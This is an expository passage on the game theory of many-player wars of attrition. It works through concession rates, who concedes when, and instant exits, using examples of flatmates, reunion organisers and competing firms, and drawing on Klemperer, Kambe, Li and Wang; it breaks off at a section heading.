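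Klemperer reports that two other ways of approaching c = 0 give the same result. In one, players can leave only at fixed dates, and the gaps between the dates shrink to zero. In the other, players who leave early win small consolation prizes that shrink to zero. This agreement is reassuring because in the two-player war the selected equilibrium can depend on the ratio between two tiny probabilities.

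Consolation prizes also appear in an older biological model by Haigh and Cannings. *The N-Player War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players* (Helgesson and Wennberg, 2012) describes this model, in which all the prizes are common knowledge. In each round, the animal with the shortest waiting time leaves and the others choose new times. The stable rule is to draw a waiting time from an exponential distribution whose average is the gain from finishing one place higher, multiplied by the number of animals that will be left after the round. With three animals and prizes of 0, 0.1 and 1, the first round lasts 0.07 units of time on average and the second lasts 0.45. If the prize for second place shrinks to zero, so does the length of the first round.

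In that model, the animals' ability to respond to an exit affects when they leave. Haigh and Cannings introduced the model in *The n-person war of attrition* (1989), which also covers a war for one prize in which each animal must keep to the waiting time it chose at the start. For a prize worth V, the stable strategy for n animals is for each to choose a waiting time of at most x with probability (1 − e^(−x/V))^(1/(n−1)). With three animals and V = 1, the first exit comes at about 0.12 on average and the war ends at about 0.44. If the animals can revise their waiting times, the first exit is immediate and the war lasts 0.5 on average. In both versions, the animals together use up resources equal to the prize on average. Under strategic independence, the ability to revise would make no difference, since no player would want to.

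Known values also allow other patterns. Levin considers five players competing for two prizes and shows that nobody can be certain to leave in the middle of the war. Such a player would fight for a while and then lose for sure, so she would do better to leave at the start. Certain exits can come at the end, though. All five may hold out for a random time, and once one of them leaves, two more may follow immediately if everyone expects those two to yield. Wang (2022), in *N-Player War of Attrition with Complete Information*, finds equilibria in which K − 1 players leave at once when the players have known values and are about equally strong. The players may coordinate on which of them leave in these equilibria, whereas with private values the players with the lowest values leave.

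### How long the wars last

The formula for T′ also gives the average length of each stage without any need to solve for the stopping times. While the current type passes from v to v + dv, stage k takes c^(k−1)·N·v·f(v)·dv/(1 − F(v)) units of time. The chance that the stage ends during that interval is (N + k)·f(v)·dv/(1 − F(v)), because any of the N + k players may be the one to leave. Dividing the time by the chance removes the distribution, and averaging over the type who actually leaves gives

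expected length of stage k = c^(k−1) · N/(N + k) · (average value of the next player to leave).

Suppose three flatmates compete for one room, and their values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The lowest value averages 1/4 and the middle one 1/2. On average, the first stage therefore lasts c · 1/3 · 1/4 = c/12 of a month and the last stage lasts 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4 of a month, for a total of 1/4 + c/12. With two flatmates and one room, the lower value averages 1/3, and the war lasts 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/6 of a month on average.

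Levin's notes give 1/24 for the first stage and 1/4 for the second at c = 1/2, which agrees with this. However, the general formula at the end of the notes has N + k − 1 where it should have N, which would make the first stage 1/12, twice the figure in Levin's example.

| Players and prizes | c close to 0 | c = 1/2 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two for one | 1/6 (5 days) | 1/6 (5 days) | 1/6 (5 days) |
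| Three for one | 1/4 (7.5 days) | 7/24 (8.75 days) | 1/3 (10 days) |
| Three for two | 1/6 (5 days) | 1/6 (5 days) | 1/6 (5 days) |
| Ten for one | 0.41 (12 days) | 0.59 (18 days) | 1.11 (33 days) |

When values are evenly spread, Ana, Ben and Chloe fighting over two rooms take as long on average as two people fighting over one. A person with a given value holds out twice as long, but the war ends when the person with the lowest value gives in, and the lowest of three values tends to be lower than the lowest of two. The two effects cancel exactly only by a coincidence of this distribution and these numbers of people and rooms. Four people competing for three rooms take less time, 4.5 days on average. If low values are rarer, with F(v) = v², the war takes about 8 days with two people and one room but about 9 with three people and two rooms.

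The cost after leaving matters more as the number of losers grows. If c is close to 0, the war for one room lasts at most half a month on average, however many people want it, because only the two who want it most fight. If c = 1, the average length grows without limit as more people compete. With a hundred people, it is 3.2 months, compared with just under 15 days when c is close to 0.

A war over public support for a bill works in the same way. Klemperer gives the example of politicians who all want a necessary but unpopular policy to pass, but who each hope that others will supply the votes. The prize is not having to support it publicly. Suppose there are five politicians, delay hurts all of them equally until the bill passes, and their values are evenly spread as before. The war lasts 4 days on average if the bill needs one supporter, 10.5 if it needs two, and 17 if it needs three. Each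 politician gives in sooner when the bill needs more supporters, but the war lasts longer because it can't end until politicians who mind more about supporting the bill also give in.

A war's length understates its total cost, because it leaves out how many people bear that cost at each moment. For three flatmates competing for one room, the total cost averages 1/2 + c/2, while the room is worth 3/4 on average to the one who gets it. If those who leave bear no further cost (c = 0), the three gain 1/4 between them on average. At c = 1/2, the quarrel uses up the whole value of the room. At c = 1, the total cost is 1, so the average flatmate ends up worse off than if the room had stayed empty and nobody had quarrelled. Giving way at once does not prevent this, because the cost continues after a flatmate leaves.

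### What revenue equivalence contributes

The revenue equivalence theorem, which linked the two-player war to an auction, is more useful here. As Klemperer states it, the theorem also covers several identical prizes, if players are risk-neutral and each wants at most one. It requires that the prizes always go to the players with the highest values and that a player with the lowest possible value expects a net gain of zero.

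When those who leave stop paying, a war for one room should satisfy both conditions. By the theorem, its total expected cost then equals the expected price in an ordinary rising auction, where the price is the second-highest value. For three flatmates, that is 1/2 on average. Once only the two with the highest values remain, they are in a two-player war, and by the same theorem the rest of it costs them, on average, the lower of their two values. This is the second-highest of the original three values, so the remaining cost is also 1/2 on average. The first stage therefore adds no cost, so it must take no time.

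This argument doesn't explain how the players sort themselves in zero time, and Klemperer calls its conclusion strictly impossible, though correct in spirit. The theorem was useful mainly because it showed that there was something to look for. According to Klemperer, many people had assumed that the war with many players would look like the two-player war with more complicated formulas. Klemperer names two exceptions, Fudenberg and Kreps, and Haigh and Cannings, who had seen a similar pattern when all the players have the same known value.

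The theorem can also be used to calculate how much players lose by having to keep paying after they leave. When c is positive, its second condition fails because someone who places no value on the room leaves immediately but still has to pay until the others finish. With c = 1/2, the other two take 1/6 of a month on average, so this person loses 1/12. The rest of the theorem's logic still holds, so every other type also does worse by 1/12 than in the auction. Across three players, the loss is 1/4, the difference between the cost of 3/4 in this war and the 1/2 that the auction would raise.

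### What the solution assumes about the players

The solution assumes that players are identical except for the values they draw. Li lists Klemperer and Bulow's model among the wars of attrition with identical players, and Wang describes it as symmetric before the players learn their values. Agastya and McAfee summarize the result as all but two firms leaving at once, even when the firms differ in privately known costs or values. That is true only if nobody can know beforehand that one firm's value is likely to be higher than another's.

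This is also why the rapid departures here differ from the instant exit that Myatt found with two players. In Myatt's case, everyone knows which player will probably give in at once, because that player's highest possible value is known to be lower. The flatmates are all equally likely to leave first, and the one who does is the one who cares least about the room.

The derivation uses this symmetry at every step. All the players still competing have the same current type, so one function T describes them all. After an exit, the others know only that each remaining value is above that of the player who left, so they are identical again and the next stage has the same form as the last. The solution is still unique only among symmetric ones. When Ana and Ben are the last two in a war for one room, they face the two-player war again, with its free constant, and only the symmetry requirement makes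 them choose the equal split.

If the players differ beforehand, they no longer share a current type, and in the last stage a player's N rivals need not contribute equally to the concession rate that keeps that player waiting. Some may contribute nothing for a time, as Chloe did in the reunion, and then the number of prizes and the number of exits are not enough to determine how fast anyone concedes.

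## Finding which players can concede at the same time

When players differ before the war starts, they may not all be conceding at the same time, so solving the war requires finding who is conceding at each moment. The indifference rates rule out some groups. They determine how fast each member must concede for the group to stay active, and if that speed is negative for any member, the group cannot concede together.

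Take the reunion again, which needs only one organiser. Each classmate may now have a different cost, a different discount rate and a different range of possible values. Let b₁, b₂ and b₃ be the indifference rates of Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's current types. (In this section, b no longer stands for Ben's current type, and c is again the cost of organising.)

### The rate at which each player concedes

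An active player concedes at a positive rate, so her current type must be indifferent between conceding now and waiting a little. For Ana, this means that the others' combined rate equals b₁. The others' combined rate is the total rate minus her own, so

total rate − Ana's rate = b₁.

Every active player has an equation like this. If M players are active, adding up their equations gives M times the total on the left, minus each player's own rate once, which leaves M − 1 times the total. Therefore

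total rate = (sum of the active players' indifference rates)/(M − 1),

and each active player's own rate is the total minus his indifference rate.

With two players, the total is b₁ + b₂, so each player's concession rate equals the other's indifference rate, as before. Suppose all three classmates are active and their current types are 3 for Ana, 2.5 for Ben and 2 for Chloe. With a cost of 1 and a discount rate of 10% per week, their indifference rates are 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The total is 0.45/2 = 0.225 per week, so Ana concedes at a rate of 0.025, Ben at 0.075 and Chloe at 0.125.

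Ana cares most about the reunion but concedes most slowly. She loses more from waiting than the others do, so she waits only if they are likely to concede soon. Ben and Chloe must therefore concede fairly quickly, which leaves little of the total concession rate for Ana. The rule that higher-value types concede first in a public-good war still holds, because it compares Ana's possible types with each other, and she still offers sooner at a value of 3 than at a value of 2. Wang makes the same distinction between how a player's behaviour depends on his own type and how it depends on his strength relative to the others.

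In Kambe's model, a player who can concede has a known value, so each player's indifference rate changes only when the set of active players does. In Li's model, values vary continuously and current types fall over time, so the rates change at every moment.

### When three players cannot all concede

With all three active, Ana's rate is (b₂ + b₃ − b₁)/2. This is positive only if

b₁ < b₂ + b₃.

In Kambe's derivation, if everyone is active, b₁ is Ben's rate plus Chloe's, b₂ is Ana's plus Chloe's, and b₃ is Ana's plus Ben's. So b₂ + b₃ exceeds b₁ by twice Ana's rate.

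When costs and discount rates are equal, indifference rates are proportional to net benefits. At the types above, Ana's net benefit of 2 is less than Ben's and Chloe's combined 2.5, so the three can be active together. If Ana's current type were 4, her net benefit would be 3 and her concession rate would have to be −0.025 per week. A concession rate can't be negative, so the three could not all be active.

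The same inequality determines whether Ana can wait while only Ben and Chloe concede. Their total concession rate is b₂ + b₃. If this is below b₁, Ana would rather organise the reunion at once than wait for them. The table gives the total concession rate per week for every set of active players when Ben's type is 2.5 and Chloe's is 2.

| Active players | Ana's type is 3 (b₁ = 0.2) | Ana's type is 4 (b₁ = 0.3) |
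|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.35; Chloe waits | 0.45; Chloe waits |
| Ana and Chloe | 0.30; Ben waits | 0.40; Ben waits |
| Ben and Chloe | 0.25; Ana waits | 0.25; Ana would concede at once |
| All three | 0.225 | impossible |

When Ana's type is 4, Ben and Chloe can fight each other only after Ana has no types left that would ever organise the reunion.

### Players whose values are known

Wang studies the prize war in which one concession ends the war and all players know each other's values and running costs. Nothing changes over time, so Wang looks for an equilibrium in which each player concedes at a constant rate, as in Maynard Smith's solution. The rates are those given above, with each indifference rate equal to the running cost divided by the value of the prize.

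In Wang's example, three firms compete in a market that has room for only two after a fall in demand. Their fixed costs differ slightly, so they lose 3, 4 and 5 per period while all three stay. A firm that survives will earn 25, 24 or 23 per period, in the same order, and Wang takes each firm's prize to be proportional to this profit. The formula gives concession rates of 0.132, 0.085 and 0.035, so the most efficient firm has a 52% chance of being the one that leaves and the least efficient has a 14% chance.

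If the fixed costs are much higher, so that the firms lose 25, 26 and 27 per period and earn 3, 2 and 1 if they survive, the indifference rates are 8.3, 13 and 27. Because 27 exceeds the sum of the other two, the formula gives the least efficient firm a concession rate of −2.8. A rate cannot be negative, so this equilibrium does not exist.

*Memoryless-Strategy Equilibria of a N-Player War of Attrition Game with Complete Information* (Wang, 2025), the published version of this work, shows that the equilibrium always exists with two players, but with three or more it exists only if the weakest player is not too weak compared with the average. The weakest player is the one with the smallest prize relative to running cost, and so the highest indifference rate. The more players there are, the more alike they must be for all of them to fight at once. With three players, the weakest player's rate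 can be at most 50% above the average of all three, and with ten, at most 11% above the average of all ten.

When the condition fails, a war is still possible, but at least one player must wait without conceding. In the second market, the most and least efficient firms can concede at a total rate of 35.3. The middle firm needs a rate of only 13 to keep waiting, so it never concedes. The two conceding firms expect a net gain of zero, while the middle firm expects about 1.3 out of a prize of 2, because it loses 26 per period for only a short time and is certain to survive.

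Wang also makes one player's cost private. Suppose three players compete for two prizes worth 10 each, and each has a running cost of 1, except that player 1's cost is 3 with probability 20%. In one equilibrium, player 1 leaves at time zero if his cost is 3, and otherwise all three concede at a rate of 0.05. The other two players, who don't know his cost, each expect to gain 2 from the chance that he leaves at once, while player 1 expects to gain nothing.

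### What concessions can look like over time

Several facts about two-player wars still hold with three or more players, and both Kambe and Li build on them.

At most one player can concede with positive probability at time zero. (If K concessions were needed, Wang shows, the limit would be K players.)

After time zero, nobody concedes with positive probability at any single moment. Suppose everyone expected Ana to offer exactly three weeks from now with probability 10%. For anyone with a value of 3 or less, a 10% chance of escaping the work is worth more than three days' delay, so Ben and Chloe would not offer during the three days before that date. Ana would then do better to offer at the start of those three days, since nobody else would offer while she waited.

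There is also never a lone active player, because he would have nobody to wait for. Concessions cannot resume after a period in which nobody concedes, because a player who planned to concede after that period would gain by conceding before it.

With two players, these rules require both to be active from the start of the war until its end. With three, they require only that at least two players be active at any moment, so a player can be inactive at the beginning or at the end.

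### Why the total rate falls when a player joins

Suppose Ana and Ben are active at types 3 and 2.5, and Chloe, whose type is 2, starts to concede as well. The total concession rate falls from 0.35 to 0.225 per week, even though three players are now active.

| | Before Chloe joins | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0.125 |
| Total | 0.35 | 0.225 |

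Ana is indifferent only if the others concede at a combined rate of 0.2, both before and after Chloe joins. Chloe now concedes at a rate of 0.125, so Ben must slow down by 0.125 to keep Ana indifferent. Ana must also slow down by 0.125 to keep Ben indifferent. Chloe adds 0.125 but Ana and Ben together slow down by 0.25, so the total concession rate falls by 0.125.

The fall in the total rate is smaller in larger groups. If ten players are active and an eleventh joins, each of the ten stays indifferent only if the other nine together cut their rates by as much as the newcomer adds, so each cuts by a ninth of that amount. The ten cuts add up to ten ninths of the newcomer's rate, so the total falls by a ninth of it. It follows from Kambe's proof that the fall is the old total minus the newcomer's indifference rate, divided by the number of players who were already active. The fall is always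 positive, because a newcomer whose indifference rate was above the old total would not have been waiting.

Until Chloe starts conceding, she faces a combined concession rate of 0.35, far more than the 0.1 that would be enough to keep her waiting. Just after she starts, the rate drops to exactly 0.1. Li points out that she causes this drop herself by starting, and that the drop makes her willing to concede. So something other than her incentives on the day before must determine when she starts.

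If all three are active and Ana runs out of types that would concede while Ben and Chloe keep conceding, the total rate would rise from 0.225 to 0.25. That is more than Ana's indifference rate of 0.2, so she would have done better to keep waiting than to finish. Kambe concludes that a player can finish before the end of the war only if another player starts conceding at that moment. The total rate therefore never rises during a war, and it drops each time the set of active players changes.

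### Counting the types that have to concede

When Ana's type is 3, the conditions so far allow every row of the table of active players. Kambe shows that if everyone were certain to be able to concede and the indifference rates were similar, any combination of players could be active at the start. Others could join at any time or never, and any one player could concede at time zero with any probability.

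The possibility that a player will never concede removes this freedom, because it limits the total probability that the player concedes. In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) use this argument for two bargainers, each of whom may be an obstinate type that never accepts less than its demand.

Suppose everyone knows Ana's and Ben's values, 3 and 2.5, but each has a 20% chance of being unable to organise anything, for example because a relative is ill. Each privately knows whether they are able to. Every classmate who is able to organise must have offered by the end of the war, so the probability that Ana has not offered must fall from 100% to exactly 20%, and so must Ben's.

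At a constant concession rate, the probability that a player is still holding out falls to 0.2 after −ln(0.2) = 1.61 divided by the rate. That takes 8 weeks for Ben, who concedes at a rate of 0.2 per week, and 10.7 weeks for Ana, whose rate is 0.15. But they have to finish conceding at the same time, like the flatmates who might be enraged.

Ana therefore has only 8 weeks for what would take her 10.7, so she offers immediately with probability 33%, which leaves just enough for her to finish after 8 weeks. Although her rate is slower, she organises the reunion in 60% of cases and Ben in 36%. In the remaining 4%, neither is able to. Concession rates alone don't reliably predict who does the work, so Wang's finding that the most efficient firm is the most likely to leave need not hold when each firm might be one that never leaves.

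Now add Chloe, with a value of 2 and the same 20% chance of being unable. If all three were active throughout, they would concede at 0.025, 0.075 and 0.125, and the time each needs would be very different:

- Ana: 64 weeks
- Ben: 21 weeks
- Chloe: 13 weeks

None of them can finish early, because any two of them alone would concede at a total rate above the third's indifference rate. All three must therefore finish after Chloe's 13 weeks. Ana would then have to offer at time zero with probability 72% and Ben with probability 47%, but only one player can have a positive probability of offering at time zero.

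With three players there are two mismatches, and the single instant exit that was enough with two players can remove only one of them. So Chloe, whose types would otherwise run out first, has to start conceding late. While she waits, Ben concedes at a rate of 0.2 instead of 0.075 and gets through his types much faster. One starting date for Chloe removes Ben's mismatch exactly, and Ana's instant exit removes Ana's.

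If Ana's value is 4, a player again has to finish early. The three can't all be active at once, and Ben and Chloe can't be active together until Ana has finished. So Ana and one of them are active until all her types have conceded, and the other becomes active at that moment because nobody can be active alone.

N players have N − 1 mismatches. The instant exit corrects one, and starting dates have to correct the other N − 2. Each player's concessions must use up exactly the types that can concede, which gives N conditions. There are also N unknowns, which are the size of the instant exit, N − 2 starting dates and the date at which the war ends. Kambe proves that there is exactly one solution, which the equal numbers of conditions and unknowns do not guarantee. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) solves a three-player bargaining game in which the same two adjustments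 appear, an immediate concession and a player who holds back at first.

The argument also applies when values vary continuously, and there three players can pass the test without all being active. Suppose Ana's and Ben's values are spread evenly between 0 and 3, and Chloe's between 0 and 1.5. At the highest types, the indifference rates are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05, which pass. But if all three started at time zero, Chloe would concede at a rate of at least 0.175 per week. She would run out of types above 1 after a little more than two weeks, while Ana's and Ben's current types were still about 2.9. Ana and Ben would then speed up to a combined rate of about 0.38. Chloe would have done better to wait for that, so she can't start at time zero.

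No player in Li's model ever runs out of types who can still concede, because types just above the cost wait arbitrarily long before conceding. Instead of finishing together, the players must have their shares of these types shrink towards zero in one fixed proportion. Small departures from this proportion grow. If Ana has conceded slightly too slowly, her current type is too high, and Ben and Chloe must concede faster to keep her waiting. But Ben needs the same combined rate from Ana and Chloe as before, and Chloe is now conceding faster, so Ana must slow down and falls further behind. Li shows that, near the end, the path can go wrong in N − 1 independent ways, the same as the number of mismatches. The only harmless departure is when all the players are ahead or behind together in the right proportion, which only moves the war earlier or later in time.

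## Solving the case of two types per player

In Kambe's model, a player's only private information is whether he is able to concede. With probability z, Ana is a never-conceding type, who can't organise the reunion but still enjoys it if somebody else does. She can't prove that she is unable to organise it, so Ben and Chloe can't tell whether her silence is strategic.

An able Ana has only one possible value, so her value can't determine when she offers. Instead, she randomises over time.

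While the war lasts, the active players must concede fast enough that each is willing to keep waiting, so the probability that nobody has conceded falls at a rate that stays above some positive number. That probability can't fall below the probability that nobody is able, so Kambe concludes that every able player will have conceded by some finite date. The solution starts from that date because it is the only moment at which the players' probabilities are known in advance.

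### Two players

A player's holding-out probability at time t is the probability, judged from the start, that he would not have conceded by t if nobody else had. It falls to a final value of z, the probability that he is unable to concede. Two players must reach their final values at the same time.

From now on, one unit of time is ten weeks, so a discount rate of 10% per week is 1 per unit. If organising costs 1, a classmate's indifference rate is their value minus 1. Suppose Ana's value is 2 and Ben's is 1.8, so their indifference rates b₁ and b₂ are 1 and 0.8. Ana is unable with probability 0.1 and Ben with probability 0.2.

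Ben concedes at a rate of 1. Going back from the end of the war, his holding-out probability rises from 0.2 and reaches 1 after ln 5 = 1.61 units, or 16 weeks. Ana concedes at a rate of 0.8, so over the same stretch hers rises from 0.1 to only 0.362. The war can't have started any earlier, because Ben's probability can't exceed 1. Ana must therefore have offered at time zero with probability 0.638. In general, when Ana is the one who exits instantly, the probability is

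1 − z₁·z₂^(−b₂/b₁).

The same formula applies to Abreu and Gul's two bargainers. Suppose each demands 60% of a sum, so that a player who concedes gets 40%, and both discount at 10% per week. Each then concedes at a rate of 0.2 per week. If the first is obstinate with probability 5% and the second with probability 1%, then at this rate a reasonable first bargainer would be sure to have conceded after 15 weeks, and a reasonable second one after 23. The second bargainer therefore gives in at once with probability 80%, only because he is thought less likely to be obstinate. If both are equally likely to be obstinate, neither gives in at once, and two reasonable bargainers expect 40% each. At least a fifth of the sum is lost, almost all of it through delay. With a 1% chance of obstinacy on each side, they fail to agree only once in 10,000 cases.

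Abreu and Gul also show that a player who becomes more impatient is weaker. His opponent must concede faster to keep him willing to wait, so the opponent finishes conceding sooner and is less likely to concede at the start. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson, in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, had earlier used a small chance of irrational play to select an equilibrium in which the weaker player concedes immediately. They also count a more impatient player as weaker.

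In a prize war, the same method corrects the odd prediction that the player who values the prize more usually loses. With a running cost of 1 and known values of 5 and 10, the player with value 10 concedes twice as fast as the other and loses two thirds of the time. If each player has a 1% chance of being a type that never concedes, then by Levin's formula the player with value 5 gives up at time zero with probability 90%, and the player with value 10 wins about 93% of the time.

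### Working backwards with more players

In a two-player war, both players are active throughout, so the only unknown is the size of the instant exit. With three or more players, we must also determine who is active at each moment. Kambe's procedure does this by working backward from the end of the war.

1. Fix a provisional end date. On that date, every player's holding-out probability equals his probability of being unable.
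2. Find who is active just before the end. Start with the two players with the lowest indifference rates, and add the others in ascending order. Add a player only if the total concession rate of the group, with him in it, is above his own indifference rate. Stop at the first player who fails.
3. Run the concession rates backwards, so that each active player's holding-out probability grows, until somebody's reaches 1. That moment is his activation time, and before it he is waiting.
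4. Take him out of the group. Then check whether any player who has been left out so far now passes the test in step 2. If so, he was active just before this moment and ran out of types who would concede exactly then.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until at most one player has a holding-out probability below 1. This is time zero. The amount by which that player's probability falls short of 1 is the probability of his instant exit.

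Step 2 requires everyone who can be active just before the end to be active. To see why, suppose Ana passes the test alongside Ben and Chloe but finished conceding earlier. If the total rate of all three is above her indifference rate, so is the combined rate of Ben and Chloe alone, and she would have done better to keep waiting. Similar reasoning shows that a player with a higher indifference rate never outlasts one with a lower rate, so the procedure can add players in order of their indifference rates.

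### Three similar players

Suppose Chloe joins Ana and Ben. Her value is 1.6, and she is unable with probability 0.3. The indifference rates are now 1, 0.8 and 0.6.

If all three are active, the total rate is 2.4/2 = 1.2. This is above Ana's indifference rate of 1, so all three are active at the end, Ana at a rate of 0.2, Ben at 0.4 and Chloe at 0.6. Going backwards, Chloe's holding-out probability reaches 1 first, after −ln(0.3)/0.6 = 2.01 units, by which point Ben's has risen to 0.446 and Ana's to 0.149.

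Before that moment, only Ana and Ben are active, at rates of 0.8 and 1. Going back another −ln(0.446) = 0.81 units raises Ben's probability to 1 and Ana's to 0.285, and the process stops there. Counting forwards, Ana offers at time zero with probability 0.715, Chloe becomes active at 0.81 (after about eight weeks), and the war ends at 2.81.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference rate | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
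| Concession rate before 0.81 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Concession rate from 0.81 to 2.81 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Holding-out probability just after time zero | 0.285 | 1 | 1 |
| At 0.81 | 0.149 | 0.446 | 1 |
| At 2.81 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chance of organising the reunion | 82% | 14% | 3% |

The total concession rate drops from 1.8 to 1.2 when Chloe becomes active. In the remaining 0.6% of cases, none of the three is able and the reunion never takes place.

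Chloe starts last although she concedes fastest once she has started, because her probability has to fall only to 0.3.

In Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's game, one central player bargains with two others at the same time and may be obstinate towards both. If one of the outer players is the most likely of the three to be obstinate, he starts late, as Chloe does. The central player then loses more by conceding than in a single negotiation, because conceding gives away both disputes at once. The other outer player must therefore concede faster early on to keep the central player waiting. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser conclude that, as a result, the central player never does better than in two separate negotiations and sometimes does worse, while the weaker outer player can gain.

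### When one player runs out of types

Now let the three values be 4, 2.5 and 2, with the same probabilities of being unable. The indifference rates are 3, 1.5 and 1. If all three players were active, the total rate would be 5.5/2 = 2.75. This is below Ana's indifference rate of 3, so she can't be active at the end. Only Ben and Chloe are active then, at rates of 1 and 1.5 respectively.

When we go back 0.80 units of time, Chloe's holding-out probability reaches 1 and Ben's is 0.446. Chloe does not concede before that moment, so somebody else has to concede alongside Ben. Ana passes the test, because her and Ben's total rate is 4.5. She therefore stops conceding when Chloe starts, and her holding-out probability at that moment is 0.1. Before then, Ana concedes at rate 1.5 and Ben at rate 3. When we go back another 0.27 units, Ben's probability reaches 1 and Ana's is 0.150, so Ana concedes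 at time zero with probability 0.850.

| | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference rate | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Concession rate before 0.27 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Concession rate from 0.27 to 1.07 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Holding-out probability just after time zero | 0.150 | 1 | 1 |
| At 0.27 | 0.1 | 0.446 | 1 |
| At 1.07 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Chance of organising the reunion | 89% | 9% | 2% |

After less than three weeks of silence, everyone knows that Ana can't organise the reunion. Ben then cuts his rate of conceding from 3 to 1, since he now only has to keep Chloe willing to wait. The total rate falls from 4.5 to 2.5. At that rate, an able Ana who had not yet offered would do so at once, so she has no reason to regret having offered by then.

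Ana can run out in this way, as no player in Li's model does, because all the able Anas have the same value.

For three players in these two patterns, the procedure gives closed formulas. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the concession rates when all three are active. The first step is to find w, Ben's holding-out probability when Chloe starts. This is z₂·z₃^(−a₂/a₃) if all three finish together and z₂·z₃^(−b₃/b₂) if Ana finishes early. The probability that Ana offers at time zero is then

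- 1 − z₁·z₃^(−a₁/a₃)·w^(−b₂/b₁) if all three finish together;
- 1 − z₁·w^(−b₂/b₁) if Ana finishes early.

These formulas assume that Chloe starts last and Ana exits instantly. Kambe guarantees both by assuming that players with higher indifference rates are no more likely to be unable. He argues that people who care more about a project will do more to make sure they could carry it out. Without this assumption, Ana may not be the one who exits instantly. If Ben in the first example were unable with probability 0.01 instead of 0.2, he would offer at time zero with probability 0.76, and Ana would never do so, although she cares more.

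### What another player does to the chance of an immediate offer

In the first example, Chloe never offers at time zero, but her presence raises the probability that Ana does from 0.638 to 0.715. In the second, that probability rises from 0.776 to 0.850.

In the first example, Chloe lowers Ana's concession rate from 0.8 to 0.2 and Ben's from 1 to 0.4, a drop of 0.6 for each. Ben's holding-out probability has to fall from 1 to 0.2 with or without Chloe. When he faces Ana alone, her holding-out probability falls by 0.8% for each 1% fall in his. When Chloe is active, it falls by only 0.5%. Ana is therefore less likely to concede during the war and has to concede with a higher probability at the start.

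Kambe proves that this holds for a group of any size if the newcomer has the lowest indifference rate, players with higher indifference rates are no more likely to be unable, and the enlarged group is similar enough for everyone to stay active until the end. The probability of an immediate offer then rises if Ana's indifference rate is above Ben's, and stays the same if the two are equal.

The second example doesn't meet the last condition, because Ana finishes early, but the probability that she offers at time zero still rises. With a fourth classmate it can fall. Suppose Dan joins, with the same value and the same chance of being unable as Chloe. After Ana has finished, Ben, Chloe and Dan are all active, and Ben concedes at a rate of 0.25 instead of 1. He must therefore be more likely to concede earlier, while Ana is still active. The probability that he is still holding out when she finishes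 is 0.299 rather than 0.446. The war between Ana and Ben lasts longer, Ana is more likely to concede during it, and the probability that she offers at time zero falls from 0.850 to 0.817.

In Kambe's example, Chloe's and Dan's values are only 1.5, and adding Dan lowers the probability that Ana offers immediately. When Chloe is the only other classmate, Ben fights Ana first and then Chloe, and Ana offers immediately with probability 0.817. When Dan joins, he and Chloe concede too slowly for Ben to stay in the war after Ana finishes, so Ben finishes together with Ana. The probability drops to 0.776, the same as if Ana and Ben had been alone.

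It can't drop further. Kambe shows that the two players with the highest indifference rates, taken alone, give a lower bound for the whole group, provided that those with higher rates are no more likely to be unable. So if Ana's indifference rate is strictly higher than Ben's and her probability of being unable approaches zero, the probability that she offers immediately approaches 1, though it can do so slowly. With indifference rates of 1 and 0.8 and the same small probability z of being unable, the bound is 1 − z^0.2. This is 0.37 when z is one in ten, 0.75 when it is one in a thousand, and 0.94 when it is one in a million.

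If Ana is able, she may even be certain to offer at time zero. Suppose her value is 4, while Ben and Chloe both have a value of 2 and the same chance of being unable. Without her, Ben and Chloe would concede at a total rate of 2, but she needs a rate of 3 to keep waiting. Ben and Chloe start and finish together, so neither can fight her beforehand, and she offers at once if she is able.

In that case, leaving people free to volunteer works better than naming one person. If the group picks Ana and gives up when she says no, the reunion happens only if she is able. She is unable with probability 0.1, so the total expected payoff is 0.9 × (8 − 1) = 6.3. In the war, she offers just as promptly, and if she can't, Ben or Chloe, who are each unable with probability 0.2, may still do it, so the total is at least 6.46.

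Between identical players, the comparison goes the other way. Suppose three classmates each value the reunion at 2 and each has a 10% chance of being unable to organise it. Naming one person yields a total of 0.9 × (6 − 1) = 4.5. The war yields at most 3, because nobody offers at time zero and each classmate expects no more than the 2 − 1 = 1 he would get by organising the reunion himself. However, naming one person works only if the group can commit to asking nobody else after a refusal, since otherwise a refusal puts the classmates back in the war.

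### When everyone is certainly able

If z is zero for every player, the procedure has no starting point. No player ever runs out of types who would concede, so a war that doesn't end at time zero has no final date, and no condition links the players' holding-out probabilities. With two players, the concession rates stay the same and only the instant exit is undetermined, but with more players the set of active players is undetermined as well.

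In the first example, where the indifference rates are similar, any combination of classmates can be active. Kambe shows that once a player becomes active, he stays active, except in the borderline case where his indifference rate equals the total concession rate of the others who remain. In other equilibria, one player offers immediately with certainty, so no war takes place.

The second example leaves fewer possibilities, and they differ a lot from the solution above. Ana must be active, because Ben and Chloe alone concede too slowly to keep her waiting, and all three can't be active together. So if there is a war, it is between Ana and Ben or between Ana and Chloe throughout, and the other classmate never takes part. With positive probabilities of being unable, Ana instead finished after less than three weeks and Chloe took her place.

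Each player would prefer to stand by while the other two fight. In the first example, Chloe expects a payoff of 0.6 when she is active, the same as if she organised the reunion immediately, and 1.03 if she stands by forever while Ana and Ben fight. Ana expects 1 when active and 1.17 when she stands by, and Ben expects 0.8 and 1.11. The three therefore disagree about which equilibrium they should play, and the game with z = 0 gives no way to choose between the equilibria.

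## Solving the case of continuous private values

In Kambe's model, everyone knows how much the reunion is worth to Ana, and only her ability to organise it is private. More often, the classmates don't know each other's values either. Li solves this case for any number of players, with values that can lie anywhere in a range. Li first circulated the paper in 2023, and the October 2026 version differs from the earlier ones in title, wording and proofs.

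### Li's model

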